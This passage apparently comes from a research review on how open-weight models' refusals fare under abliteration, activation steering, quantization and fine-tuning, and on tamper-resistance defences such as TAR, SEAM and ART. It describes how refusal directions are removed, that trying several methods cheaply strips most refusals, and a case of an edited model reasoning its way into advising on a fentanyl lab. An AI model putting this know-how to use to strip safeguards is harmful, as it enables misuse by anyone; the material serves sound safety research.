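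Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may have learned what deliberation looks like without learning to deliberate, because they imitate traces instead of discovering useful ones through reinforcement learning. The comparison with gpt-oss-20b can't prove this, since that model is also larger and had its own safety training. But if imitation is the cause, refusals learned from safety datasets such as STAR-1 and SafeChain might depend on how a trace begins, because those datasets also teach by imitation.

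Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, place the decisive moment at the end of the reasoning trace rather than the start. They trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it throughout each trace. In the distilled R1 models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Safer models, such as Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

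These findings conflict less than they seem to. The probe learned to separate harmful requests that the model refused from ordinary questions that it answered, so it may partly detect a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse. A high score in the middle of a trace could then mean only that the model still recognises the request as harmful, as the fine-tuned chat models of Cao and colleagues did. The drop in score would mark where the model starts to answer anyway, even if the first sentence had already made an answer likely.

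Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier text to the current position. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10% in poorly aligned models, so deleting parts of a reasoning model can also make it refuse more. The researchers warn that this can damage other abilities, and that switching off too many heads can make the output collapse.

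### Removing the direction from four reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed refusal directions from their four models. They tried two directions per model, one from activations at the end of the prompt and one from activations during the trace, so the table gives ranges. The middle columns cover 487 requests held out for testing. The researchers counted a request as refused if its average StrongREJECT score was below 0.4. The last column covers 24 requests that all four original models always refused.

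| Model | Refused before (%) | Refused after (%) | StrongREJECT score afterwards, 24 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7 | 0.4–10.1 | 0.29–0.89 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8 | 3.9–4.1 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 7.5–8.5 | 0.50–0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4 | 3.5–7.0 | 0.52–0.56 |

The gpt-oss-20b row is the most relevant to whether safety training survives, because it is the only one of the four models with documented safety training of its reasoning. At most 7.5% of the increase in refusals from that training remained after the edit (7.0/93.4), and that upper bound assumes the model would have refused nothing before the training. Deliberative alignment therefore held up about as badly against this edit as it did when Wallace and colleagues trained the refusals out of gpt-oss-120b. The distilled models refused less often before the edit, so their refusal rates had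 less room to fall.

It was harder to get the models to comply with the 24 requests in the last column. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that removing the refusal direction works less reliably on reasoning models than earlier work found for chat models, although they did not test chat models for comparison. The two directions were also quite different within the same model, which suggests that refusal in reasoning models depends on more than one direction.

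Part of this apparent resistance comes from damage the edit did to the model. With one of the two directions removed, gpt-oss-20b failed to finish 40% of its reasoning traces, sometimes looping or producing gibberish, and the researchers scored those attempts as zero. The overall average was 0.56, so the attempts that did finish must have averaged about 0.94 (0.56/0.60). An attacker who gets gibberish can ask again, so an edit that works 60% of the time is nearly as useful to them as one that always works. With the other direction removed, only 4% of attempts failed but the average score was 0.52, so the model did resist some requests.

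The edit changed the reasoning traces as well as the answers. The original gpt-oss-20b cited its policy and refused a request for help with a fentanyl laboratory. After the edit, its trace included speculation that the user might be a scientist and the laboratory might be for research, and the model then gave advice. This closely resembles the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach found after harmless reasoning training, although the evidence here is a few printed examples.

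### What removal does to reasoning ability

The edited models usually scored lower than the originals on three tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. One of the tests, AIME, has so few questions that a drop near 5% is hard to distinguish from chance.

Studies of models answering without a reasoning trace found smaller losses. Young edited ten models in several ways and measured average changes of −4.2 to +0.9 percentage points across five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) abliterated Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model. Its scores on three general ability tests changed by less than a point, but its score on a fourth test, of truthfulness, fell by 7.1 points.

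Reasoning may be more fragile than other abilities, because a long trace gives an edit many chances to cause an error and later steps build on earlier ones. But Young used an automated search that favoured edits with little effect on the model's ordinary output, as did Wuhrmann and colleagues, and this probably explains some of the difference. Halloran's finding that abliteration reduced ability less than fine-tuning also covered three reasoning models. None of these studies edited a model and then compared how much ability it lost with reasoning switched on and off, which would be a simple way to settle the question.

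### Does the trace protect the model?

If refusal depends partly on the trace, editing the activations might not be enough to remove it. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Single Direction*, using the 8B distilled R1 model and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered the model away from refusal and varied what happened to the trace.

| Trace | Steering during the answer | Refusals reversed (%) |
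|---|---|---|
| Original, kept fixed | Yes | 39 |
| None | Yes | 70 |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94 |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48 |

With the original trace in place, steering failed on 61% of requests. Deleting the trace made steering work far better, so the trace had been supporting the refusal. A trace written under steering reversed 48% of refusals even after the steering stopped. If this trace and the steering had worked independently, together they would have reversed about 68% (1 − 0.61 × 0.52). They reversed 94%, which suggests that each makes the other more effective.

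The 39% result supports Yang and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models are more robust to changes in their activations alone, but the result has little bearing on open weights. A person who abliterates a model changes it before it starts to reason, so the edit also affects its trace. The trace can protect the model only if the attacker leaves it unaltered, and someone who controls the weights has no reason to do that. The closest match to this case in the experiment is the third row, where almost nothing of the original refusal was left.

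The 70% result probably differs from SafeChain's because the two studies used different requests. In SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues made a distilled model almost completely safe by forcing it to skip its trace, but most of the traces in their test led towards harmful answers. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model refused after reasoning, so the original traces supported refusal. A trace seems to strengthen whichever response it supports, so removing it can help or hurt safety, depending on the trace.

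This small experiment tested one model and used steering instead of a permanent edit. The automated judge agreed with human labels on 43 of 50 responses, which is accurate enough to trust the gap between 39% and 94%, but not differences of a few points.

### Are newer models harder to abliterate?

Open models might be getting harder to abliterate. Some researchers have developed training methods to make refusal survive abliteration, and the developer of a newer abliteration method reports that removing a direction works poorly on recent models. Young tested this in November 2026 on an older and a newer model from each of four families, plus a pair of small Qwen models. He edited every model with three or four direction-based methods and with the newer method, which adjusts the weights without identifying a direction. He measured how many of 972 harmful requests each version refused.

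The third column below gives the average refusal rate across the direction-based methods, and the last gives the lowest rate any method achieved. All figures are percentages of requests refused, with the older model first.

| Pair | Unedited | Direction removed, average | Most effective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8, 89.9 | 31.3, 42.1 | 3.9, 14.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88.3, 89.3 | 61.4, 66.1 | 26.6, 0.6 |
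| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2, 84.1 | 21.5, 58.3 | 3.6, 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 2409, 3.2 | 55.7, 73.6 | 14.5, 13.2 | 3.7, 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1, 88.5 | 24.8, 42.1 | 4.7, 18.0 |

After direction-based removal, the newer models refused between 1 percentage point less (Mistral) and 37 points more (OLMo) than the older ones, so resistance did not rise in every pair. In both Qwen pairs, the newer model already refused more before any edit, by 13 and 16 points, which accounts for nearly all of the increase after removal. Gemma's increase came entirely from a set of malicious-code requests that Young compiled himself. On the public test sets, the newer Gemma refused less often after removal than the older one.

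Only OLMo shows a convincing increase in resistance to the edit. Before editing, the two OLMo models refused almost equally often. After direction-based removal, the newer model refused 45 percentage points more of the public requests and 5 points more of the code requests than the older one. Young did not establish why. The newer model's safety training may spread refusal over more directions, but differences in architecture can also make the same edit less effective, even if safety training has not improved.

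The last column matters more for misuse, because someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can try several methods and keep the best result. By that measure, every newer model lost most of its refusals. Testing only one method can make a model seem more robust than it is. Gemma-4-31B refused 90% of requests after one direction-based edit, the same as before the edit, but only 0.6% after the newer method.

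These figures understate what an attacker can achieve. Young limited each search to 100 attempts and rejected edits that changed the model's output too much. Some abliterated versions that other people had already published did better. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's best version, and its average ability score had changed by less than a point.

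A typical direction-based search on one of the larger models took 18 minutes on a single graphics card. That costs about a dollar at the rental prices used earlier, even less than harmful fine-tuning.

The comparison between generations is still rough. Young relied mainly on one automated judge, with a second as a check and no human labels. The main judge's developer also makes OLMo and trained both OLMo models on some of the same prompts as the judge, but the second judge found a similar increase. He ran each search on the larger models only once. When he repeated the searches on the small pair, the refusal rate typically changed by 9 points and in one case by 25, which is more than most of the differences between generations.

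Young also switched reasoning off in every test, so his results show how well refusals survive in these models' direct answers, but not whether reasoning would have made the newer models more resistant. Yang and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that it would have helped much.

### Side effects on decisions that involve no refusal

People who publish abliterated models often present them as the original model without the refusals. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this claim on a task with nothing to refuse. He had two models and their abliterated versions predict whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall over the following week. Every model received the same analysts' notes, and together they made 21,600 predictions. Short-term stock movements are close to random, so a consistent difference between two versions of a model would reflect a change in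 inclination, not skill.

Both abliterated models predicted more often that a stock would rise, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma-4-26B and 7.4 points for Qwen3-30B. The market rose over most of the 18 weeks, but the increase also appeared in the weeks when it fell. Both models used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own predictions. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 for Qwen and fell by 0.008 for Gemma, so abliteration's effect on one model doesn't reliably predict its effect on another. Neither abliterated model got better at picking stocks.

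Fafuła took more care than most to rule out other causes, discarding one full run after finding that the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated file that garbled its instructions. But both edited models came from the same publisher, whose exact method is not public, and he tested no version with a random edit of similar size. The optimism might therefore come from disturbing the weights in general rather than from losing the refusal direction. The Qwen model does not write a reasoning trace, so the study provides little evidence about how abliteration changes decisions that a model reasons through.

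*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes that missing control for a different side effect. Its experiments tested whether a model could detect that an artificial concept had been inserted into its activations. Removing the refusal direction improved detection in all five models tested, by between 15 and 58 percentage points under the most favourable conditions. Removing a random direction of the same size mostly gave no improvement. At least some side effects therefore come from the refusal direction itself, perhaps because it also makes models less likely to report anything odd about themselves.

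Abliteration can have harmful side effects even when users have legitimate reasons for wanting fewer refusals. Wuhrmann and colleagues sought a model to translate and summarise criminal cases for Switzerland's highest court, where rulings often describe sexual violence in detail. The original Llama refused 6.8% of these tasks, while the abliterated version refused none, with almost no loss of quality. But on a separate set of plainly harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 14.5% to 55.5%, a risk the court's work did not require. A one-sentence instruction telling the original model that it was working for the court halved refusals without changing the weights.

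## Does quantization weaken safety?

Quantizing a model to 8 bits rarely changes how often it refuses harmful requests. At 4 bits, some models lose most of their refusals, many barely change and a few refuse more. The largest losses occur in models with about 3 billion parameters or fewer. Nearly all of this evidence comes from chat models or from reasoning models with their reasoning switched off.

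### How rounding changes a weight

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarse grid. Software usually splits the weights into small groups, often of 64 or 128, and gives each group its own grid. Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.30. Four bits can represent 16 values, with 15 gaps between them, so the step size is 0.60/15, or 0.04. A weight of 0.115 falls between the grid values 0.10 and 0.14 and becomes 0.10, an error of 0.015. No error in this group can exceed half a step, or 0.02. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, give the general formula:

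Q(w) = s × round((w − z)/s) + z

Here s is the step size and z is a fixed point on the grid (−0.30 in the example). With 8 bits the same range holds 256 values, and the largest possible error falls to about 0.0012, a seventeenth of the 4-bit error. With 2 bits the error rises to 0.10.

The simplest 4-bit method, round-to-nearest, only rounds each weight to the nearest available 4-bit value. AWQ rescales important weights before rounding them, and GPTQ adjusts the weights it hasn't yet rounded to compensate for earlier rounding errors. Q4_K_M is a 4-bit format for llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer.

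### Why close decisions flip

Rounding errors from quantization slightly change the probabilities a model assigns to possible responses. If refusal was much more likely than compliance, the change has no visible effect, but if the two were close, it can change which one the model produces.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, measured this in reward models, which score other models' responses. Let m be the gap between the scores of two responses before quantization, and σ the typical amount by which quantization changes that gap. If the changes follow a bell curve, the chance that the model's preference flips is

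P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of half σ flips 31% of the time, a gap of 2σ about 2% and a gap of 3σ about 0.1%. Across 30 combinations of model and 4-bit method, between 89% and 100% of flips involved gaps below 2σ. About 25% of the smallest model's decisions were that close, compared with 7% for the largest, which helps explain why small models suffer more. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports a similar concentration. The 16% of questions on which one model was least sure accounted for 86% to 100% of its flips.

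Flips in opposite directions can cancel out. One of Shewale and colleagues' 1B models changed 119 of 2,985 decisions, but 60 got worse and 59 got better, so its accuracy hardly changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) had already described this effect in question answering. Similarly, a quantized model could start answering some harmful requests and stop answering others while its attack success rate stays the same.

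The formula is less reliable for refusals. It badly underestimated flips in one of the three text-generating models that Shewale and colleagues tested as judges. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes another study that found a similar underestimate for refusals, although the refusals that broke were still the ones with the smallest margins. A safety fine-tune that makes a model refuse by only a small margin is therefore probably more vulnerable to quantization than one that leaves a wide margin.

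### Conflicting results at 4 bits

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that every quantization method it tested weakens safety. In its most striking result, the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 0.3% to 42.4% after AWQ, but only the second figure comes from a test that varied the sampling settings to get around refusals. When both versions were tested that way, the average over six settings rose from 24.6% to 36.4%. The average was nearly as high at 8 bits (34.6%), which is hard to attribute to rounding errors because they are much smaller at that precision. The other three methods also train the model on extra data. With ten harmful examples in that data, the 4-bit Llama's attack success rate reached 71% to 85%, but this is mostly the effect of harmful fine-tuning.

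*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found that 4-bit AWQ quantization left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it in seven of nine models. Safety worsened most clearly in SmolLM3-3B, which was the least safe model before quantization.

The best method also depends on the model. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) found that QUIK, which leaves some important weights unrounded, kept Llama-3.1-8B as safe as before, while AWQ made it slightly less safe. On Mistral-7B, AWQ preserved safety better than QUIK, which reduced the share of safe responses by 8.4 percentage points.

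The table below adds results from four more sources. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) audited six models with up to about 7B parameters. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) and *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) both tested Qwen3 models, and *MOMAT* (2026) compared two sizes of Llama 2. Positive numbers mean the model became less safe. They are increases in harmful or unsafe responses, except in Kadadekar's rows, where they are decreases in refusals.

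| Model | 4-bit method | Change (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +61.8 | Kadadekar |
| Qwen3-1.7B | INT4 | +20.9 | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B | NF4 | −1.6 | Prosvirnin and colleagues |
| SmolLM3-3B | AWQ | +17.5 | Prasad and Pal |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | +22.7 | Kadadekar |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | +1.0 | Kaya |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Round-to-nearest | −10.3 | Kaya |
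| Qwen3-4B | INT4 | +4.3 | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | AWQ | −3.7 | Agnihotri and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | NF4 | 0.0 | Prosvirnin and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | AWQ | +11.8 | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | W4A8 (activations at 8 bits) | +3.0 to +4.4 | *MOMAT* |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | +15.9 | Kadadekar |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | +1.7 | Kharinaev and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ | +3.6 | Kharinaev and colleagues |
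| Gemma-2-9B | NF4 | 0.0 | Prosvirnin and colleagues |
| Llama-2-13B | W4A8 (activations at 8 bits) | −2.0 to −0.7 | *MOMAT* |

Model size explains part of the pattern, but AWQ gave very different results on the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. Different tests may explain this. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests, while Kaya used jailbreak prompts, and the unquantized model already complied with 45% of those. The two AWQ versions may also differ, since the result of AWQ depends on the software and sample text used.

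The large rise for Qwen3-1.7B is probably exaggerated. Agnihotri and colleagues found that the share of incoherent responses rose from 3% to 42%, and their judge may have counted some of them as compliance. Prosvirnin and colleagues used a StrongREJECT scorer and a different 4-bit method, and found no increase in the same model. With only 300 requests, the changes of about 4 points for Qwen3-4B could be due to chance.

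The effect of bit width is more consistent. Across Kadadekar's models, the largest change in the refusal rate was 2.6 percentage points for an 8-bit format, 2.7 for Q4_K_M and 16.4 for a format of roughly 2 bits. Kharinaev and colleagues had five language specialists rate Llama-3.1-8B's responses. At 2 bits, unsafe responses rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, and gibberish or repetition from 0.7% to 6.3%. An abliterated version of the same model, with its refusal behavior deliberately removed, gave unsafe responses 37.0% of the time, so even 2-bit quantization weakened safety much less than abliteration did.

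### Quality scores miss the loss

Quantization can weaken a model's safety without lowering its measured quality. Kadadekar tested 51 versions of six models in June 2026, and in nine of them refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while the main quality score held steady or improved. Seven of the nine were quantized with AWQ or GPTQ. A company that tested safety only after seeing a drop in quality could have released all nine without a safety test.

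The quality measures were BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which compare a response with a reference answer, and a coherence score. Kadadekar paired these with several safety measures, making 36 combinations. Every combination had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others, so no quality score could reliably warn of lost safety across models. The 1B Llama model's BERTScore rose by 8 points as its refusals collapsed. Quantization is unlikely to have improved the model's writing, so the higher score may reflect a change in style.

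Examining the refusal direction inside the models didn't help much either, because it stayed almost the same (cosine similarity above 0.97) in every quantized version Kadadekar examined, including those that had lost most of their refusals. The wording of refusals was a better sign, because the damaged versions began them in more varied ways. Kadadekar turned this into a screening score that flagged all nine damaged versions and one near miss, but chose the thresholds using the same data, so the score may do worse on other models. Companies have little reason to rely on a substitute, since testing refusals directly is simple.

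### Is quantization worse than random noise?

4-bit quantization slightly changes nearly every weight in a model, but it did not consistently weaken refusals when Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in November 2026. Two of them shifted significantly, in opposite directions. When given the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B went on to give harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

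Kaya then made versions of both models with artificial errors of the same size as the real ones. For some versions, Kaya shuffled the real rounding errors within each group of weights, and for others, used random numbers. Across the six versions, the average shift was +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, so changes of this size don't generally weaken refusals. Real quantization did more harm than the artificial errors did on average in Qwen, and less in Llama.

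Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error. That is probably right, but it doesn't mean that rounding is a special kind of damage. Reversing the rounding errors reversed the estimated shifts, and doubling them made the shifts larger, but small random errors should behave in the same way. If E is any small change to the weights and a is its scale, then

change in compliance ≈ a × (g · E)

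where g measures how sensitive compliance is to each weight. Changing the sign of a changes the sign of the result, whatever produced E. The six random versions of Llama also shifted by anywhere from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the averages conceal this. The real shift of −10.3 was larger than any of them, but six is a small sample. For practical purposes, a 4-bit version resembles a single random draw that could make the model more or less safe, and its developer has to test it to find out.

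Kaya's 8-bit versions and two Q4_K_M versions showed no significant shift, which fits Kadadekar's results for Q4_K_M. But one of Kadadekar's six Q4_K_M versions still failed the wider safety checks, so the format does not guarantee safety. Kaya also notes that someone can prepare a model to misbehave only after it is quantized.

### Reasoning models and long traces

Quantization could affect reasoning models more than other models because a long trace gives rounding more chances to introduce an error. If rounding changed an important word once in every 1,000 tokens on average, a 25-token refusal would have no such changes 98% of the time, but a 3,000-token trace would have none only 5% of the time. The model might correct the change later in the trace, or it might keep reasoning from it. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that rewording a trace's first sentence could reverse a distilled model's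 decision to refuse, so even a small early change could matter.

Severe quantization disrupts reasoning. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that one 3-bit version of the 1.5B distilled R1 model wrote traces that were 32% longer, and that across models the largest accuracy losses tended to come with the longest traces. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), traces at 2 bits more often looped or hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The increase was especially large in Qwen3-8B and only mild in Qwen3-32B. Neither set of results covers safety.

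Only one published study appears to have quantized reasoning models after a safety fine-tune and tested them with reasoning switched on. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5B and an 8B model with reinforcement learning on SafeChain's requests, then quantized both with GPTQ. At 4 bits, with reasoning traces of about 512 tokens, the share of safe responses fell from 40% to 10%. At most a quarter of the safety gain survived (10/40), and less if the model gave any safe responses before the safety fine-tune. The 8-bit versions lost only 3% to 7%.

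This is weak evidence, since the test had just 60 jailbreak prompts and the drop from 40% to 10% amounts to 18 responses. 4-bit quantization also sharply reduced scores in science and mathematics, so the models may have been failing in general rather than losing their safety training. Longer traces were safer at every precision, which is some evidence against the idea that errors build up as a trace gets longer.

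Prosvirnin and colleagues tested another safety-tuned model, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, with its reasoning switched off. Its harmful response rate barely changed, from 34.5% to 32.9%, when the model was quantized to 4 bits. Ordinary Qwen3-4B scored only 4.8%. SafeRL scored higher because it replaces plain refusals with long explanations and safer suggestions, many of which the scorer counted as harmful. By this measure the safety fine-tune had produced no gain, so the test can't show whether a gain would survive quantization.

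### Quantizing with safety in mind

Ordinary methods try to keep a model's outputs as close as possible to the original's on sample text, without giving refusals any special weight. Wee and colleagues add a contrastive alignment loss:

L = KL(tuned ‖ quantized) − α × KL(pretrained ‖ quantized)

KL divergence measures how much two models' predictions for the next token differ. Minimising L keeps the quantized model close to the safety-trained original and away from the version that was only pretrained. The first term covers the 500 tokens that the safety-trained model considers most likely, and the second covers the 500 on which the two reference models disagree most. The method needs no safety data, and for a 7B model it took 26 minutes instead of 22.

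With both weights and activations at 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5% for the best ordinary method. The pretrained model scored 50.3% and the safety-trained one 62.6%, so the quantized model kept 80% of the gain from safety training, up from 59%. However, SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety and doesn't measure refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues found that abliterated Llama-3.1-8B got exactly the same average score as the original, even though it gave about five times as many unsafe responses. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that a model would still refuse.

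*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) proposes protecting the weights that matter most. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this with AWQ, keeping the weights most important to safety at 16 bits. With this protection, Llama-2's average attack success rate was 25.0%, almost the same as before quantization. But if they kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, their default share elsewhere, the model would average about 11 bits per weight and lose more than half of the memory saving.

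### Repair after quantization

Chen and colleagues' main method, Q-resafe, repairs an already quantized model. It gives the same prompts to the original and quantized models, then trains the quantized one to favor the original's responses, changing only the weights most important to safety. For a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat model, this lowered the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 GPU-hours. Limiting training to those weights mainly saves time, since ordinary preference training worked about as well but took three to eight times as long.

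Quantization can even repair safety lost in earlier fine-tuning. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts with a chat model that refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. It trains probes on the original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then chooses quantization settings so that the probes again classify activations for harmful requests as harmful, while activations for harmless requests are preserved as accurately as possible. After fine-tuning on everyday instructions mixed with 20% harmful data, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful response rate of 51%. 8-bit quantization with this method reduced it to 11%, with little change in accuracy, and took under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Both methods depend on the person quantizing the model wanting it to be safe.

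### Models that ship in 4-bit form

Developers can avoid the problem for their own release by doing safety training at the precision in which the model will ship, so that training adjusts to the rounding errors. Chen and colleagues suggest research on quantization-aware training designed for safety, but some developers already train models for release at low precision. According to OpenAI's model card, the company post-trained gpt-oss with most of its weights in MXFP4, a format that uses about 4.25 bits per weight. Kimi K3 also ships in roughly 4-bit form, judging by the size of its published weights (about 4.5 bits per parameter), but the precision Moonshot used for safety training can't be inferred from the size.

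The gpt-oss models were trained for 4-bit precision and reliably refuse harmful requests by default. Converting their weights to another low-precision format may make refusals less reliable, because this introduces new rounding errors. Training for 4 bits also did not protect the refusals from deliberate removal, since further training and abliteration each eliminated nearly all of them.

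## Can a developer make safety survive modification?

Before releasing a model, developers can make its refusals somewhat harder to remove, but no defence that outsiders have tested stops a person who sets out to remove them. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data holds up better, although it helps only with harms that depend on specialist knowledge. Nearly all of the evidence comes from chat models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

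### Training against simulated attacks

Ordinary safety training rewards a model for refusing as it stands. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), rewards it for still refusing after an attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), who re-tested the method in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe how each round of training works:

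1. The developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful answers for several steps, as an attacker would.
2. The developer measures how far the attacked copy now prefers harmful answers to refusals.
3. The developer changes the original weights in whatever direction would have made the attacked copy safer.
4. To protect ordinary abilities, the developer also trains the original on harmless text and keeps its internal activations close to those of the starting model.

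In symbols, training minimises

L(θ) = E[H(A(θ))] + λR(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, H for harmfulness and R for the loss of ordinary ability. E averages over the simulated attacks, and λ sets how much lost ability counts. The developer chooses which attacks to simulate, so a low value of L is no guarantee against any other attack.

TamperBench searches for the fine-tuning settings that do the most damage to each model. Hossain and colleagues found that the released TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a worst-case StrongREJECT score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. Of the other four released defences, only CRL showed any improvement, mainly under benign fine-tuning, where the average score was 0.26 instead of 0.35.

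TAR's improvement came with a large drop in general performance. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 of the 27 percentage points lost came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Guessing would score about 0.10, since most questions offer ten options. A model this damaged also writes vaguer and less convincing harmful answers, which lowers its StrongREJECT score even when it complies. Some of TAR's apparent resistance is therefore probably lost ability, and a developer could get the same effect by releasing a weaker model.

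### Making harmful fine-tuning damage the model

SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient of a loss, which is the direction that raises the loss fastest. Let h be the gradient for harmful answers and b the gradient for harmless tasks. One harmful fine-tuning step of size η then changes the loss on harmless tasks by approximately

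−η × |h| × |b| × cos(h, b)

SEAM trains the model to make the cosine between h and b as negative as possible, so that they point in opposite directions. If both have length 1 and the cosine is −0.8, an attacker's step of size 0.1 raises the loss on harmless tasks by 0.08. As the attacker continues, the damage should build up until the model complies with every request but performs poorly on all tasks. SEAM also trains the model to make harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely.

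Kuo and colleagues applied both defences to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested them against harmful fine-tuning and abliteration. MMLU measures general knowledge, and the other columns give attack success rates in percent on requests from the BeaverTails dataset. Two separate experiments included abliteration.

| Version | MMLU (%) | No attack | Harmful fine-tuning | Abliteration, first experiment | Abliteration, second experiment |
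|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 68.0 | 13 | 76.6 | 85 | 99 |
| SEAM | 63.0 | 2 | 73.4 | 73 | 98 |
| TAR | 47.4 | 5 | 50.4 | 26 | 83 |

SEAM did almost nothing to stop abliteration, because abliteration takes no training steps on harmful answers and so never triggers the damage that SEAM is designed to cause. The abliterated SEAM model scored 61.5% on MMLU, almost the same as before the edit. The fine-tuning column tests SEAM less completely, because attack success rate doesn't measure how much general ability the fine-tuned model lost.

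TAR did better against fine-tuning but lost 20 points on MMLU. Its resistance to abliteration is hard to judge because the attack success rate was 26% in one experiment and 83% in the other. On a different set of requests, the paper reports both 33% and 77% for TAR under what appears to be the same attack. These measurements need to be repeated before anyone relies on them.

The abliteration figures in the first experiment also favor the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues created up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version gave harmful content. With a single edit, chosen in advance using other requests, the share of requests answered was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. But ten such edits recovered about 85% of the full effect on average, and trying ten takes little work.

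### Spreading refusal out

Abliteration works because much of a model's refusal depends on a single direction in its activations. Ordinary safety training also concentrates refusal in the first few tokens of a response. Several groups have tried to spread refusal across more directions and more tokens.

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small chat models on extended refusals, which explain in detail what is wrong with a request before declining it. They wanted to spread the refusal signal over many tokens. They report that abliteration then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for the original models.

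Nobody appears to have tested this defense independently, and there is some reason to doubt it would work on reasoning models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b already discusses its policy in a reasoning trace before it refuses, which spreads the refusal over far more text than an extended refusal does. Yamaguchi and colleagues still eliminated most of its refusals by removing one direction. OpenAI did not train the model to resist abliteration, so the comparison is only suggestive.

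A related approach trains a model to return to refusing after its response has begun with harmful text. In an outside test by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data undid most of the effect.

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies the idea behind TAR to abliteration. At each training step, they find a refusal direction in every layer and delete it from the layer where the deletion makes harmful answers most likely. They then change the original weights so that the edited model would be less likely to give those answers. On the Llama model, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65%, but it did not lower the success rate of harmful fine-tuning (76.8%, against 76.6% without ART). Adding ART to TAR gave the best result across the two attacks, though fine-tuning still succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration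 67%.

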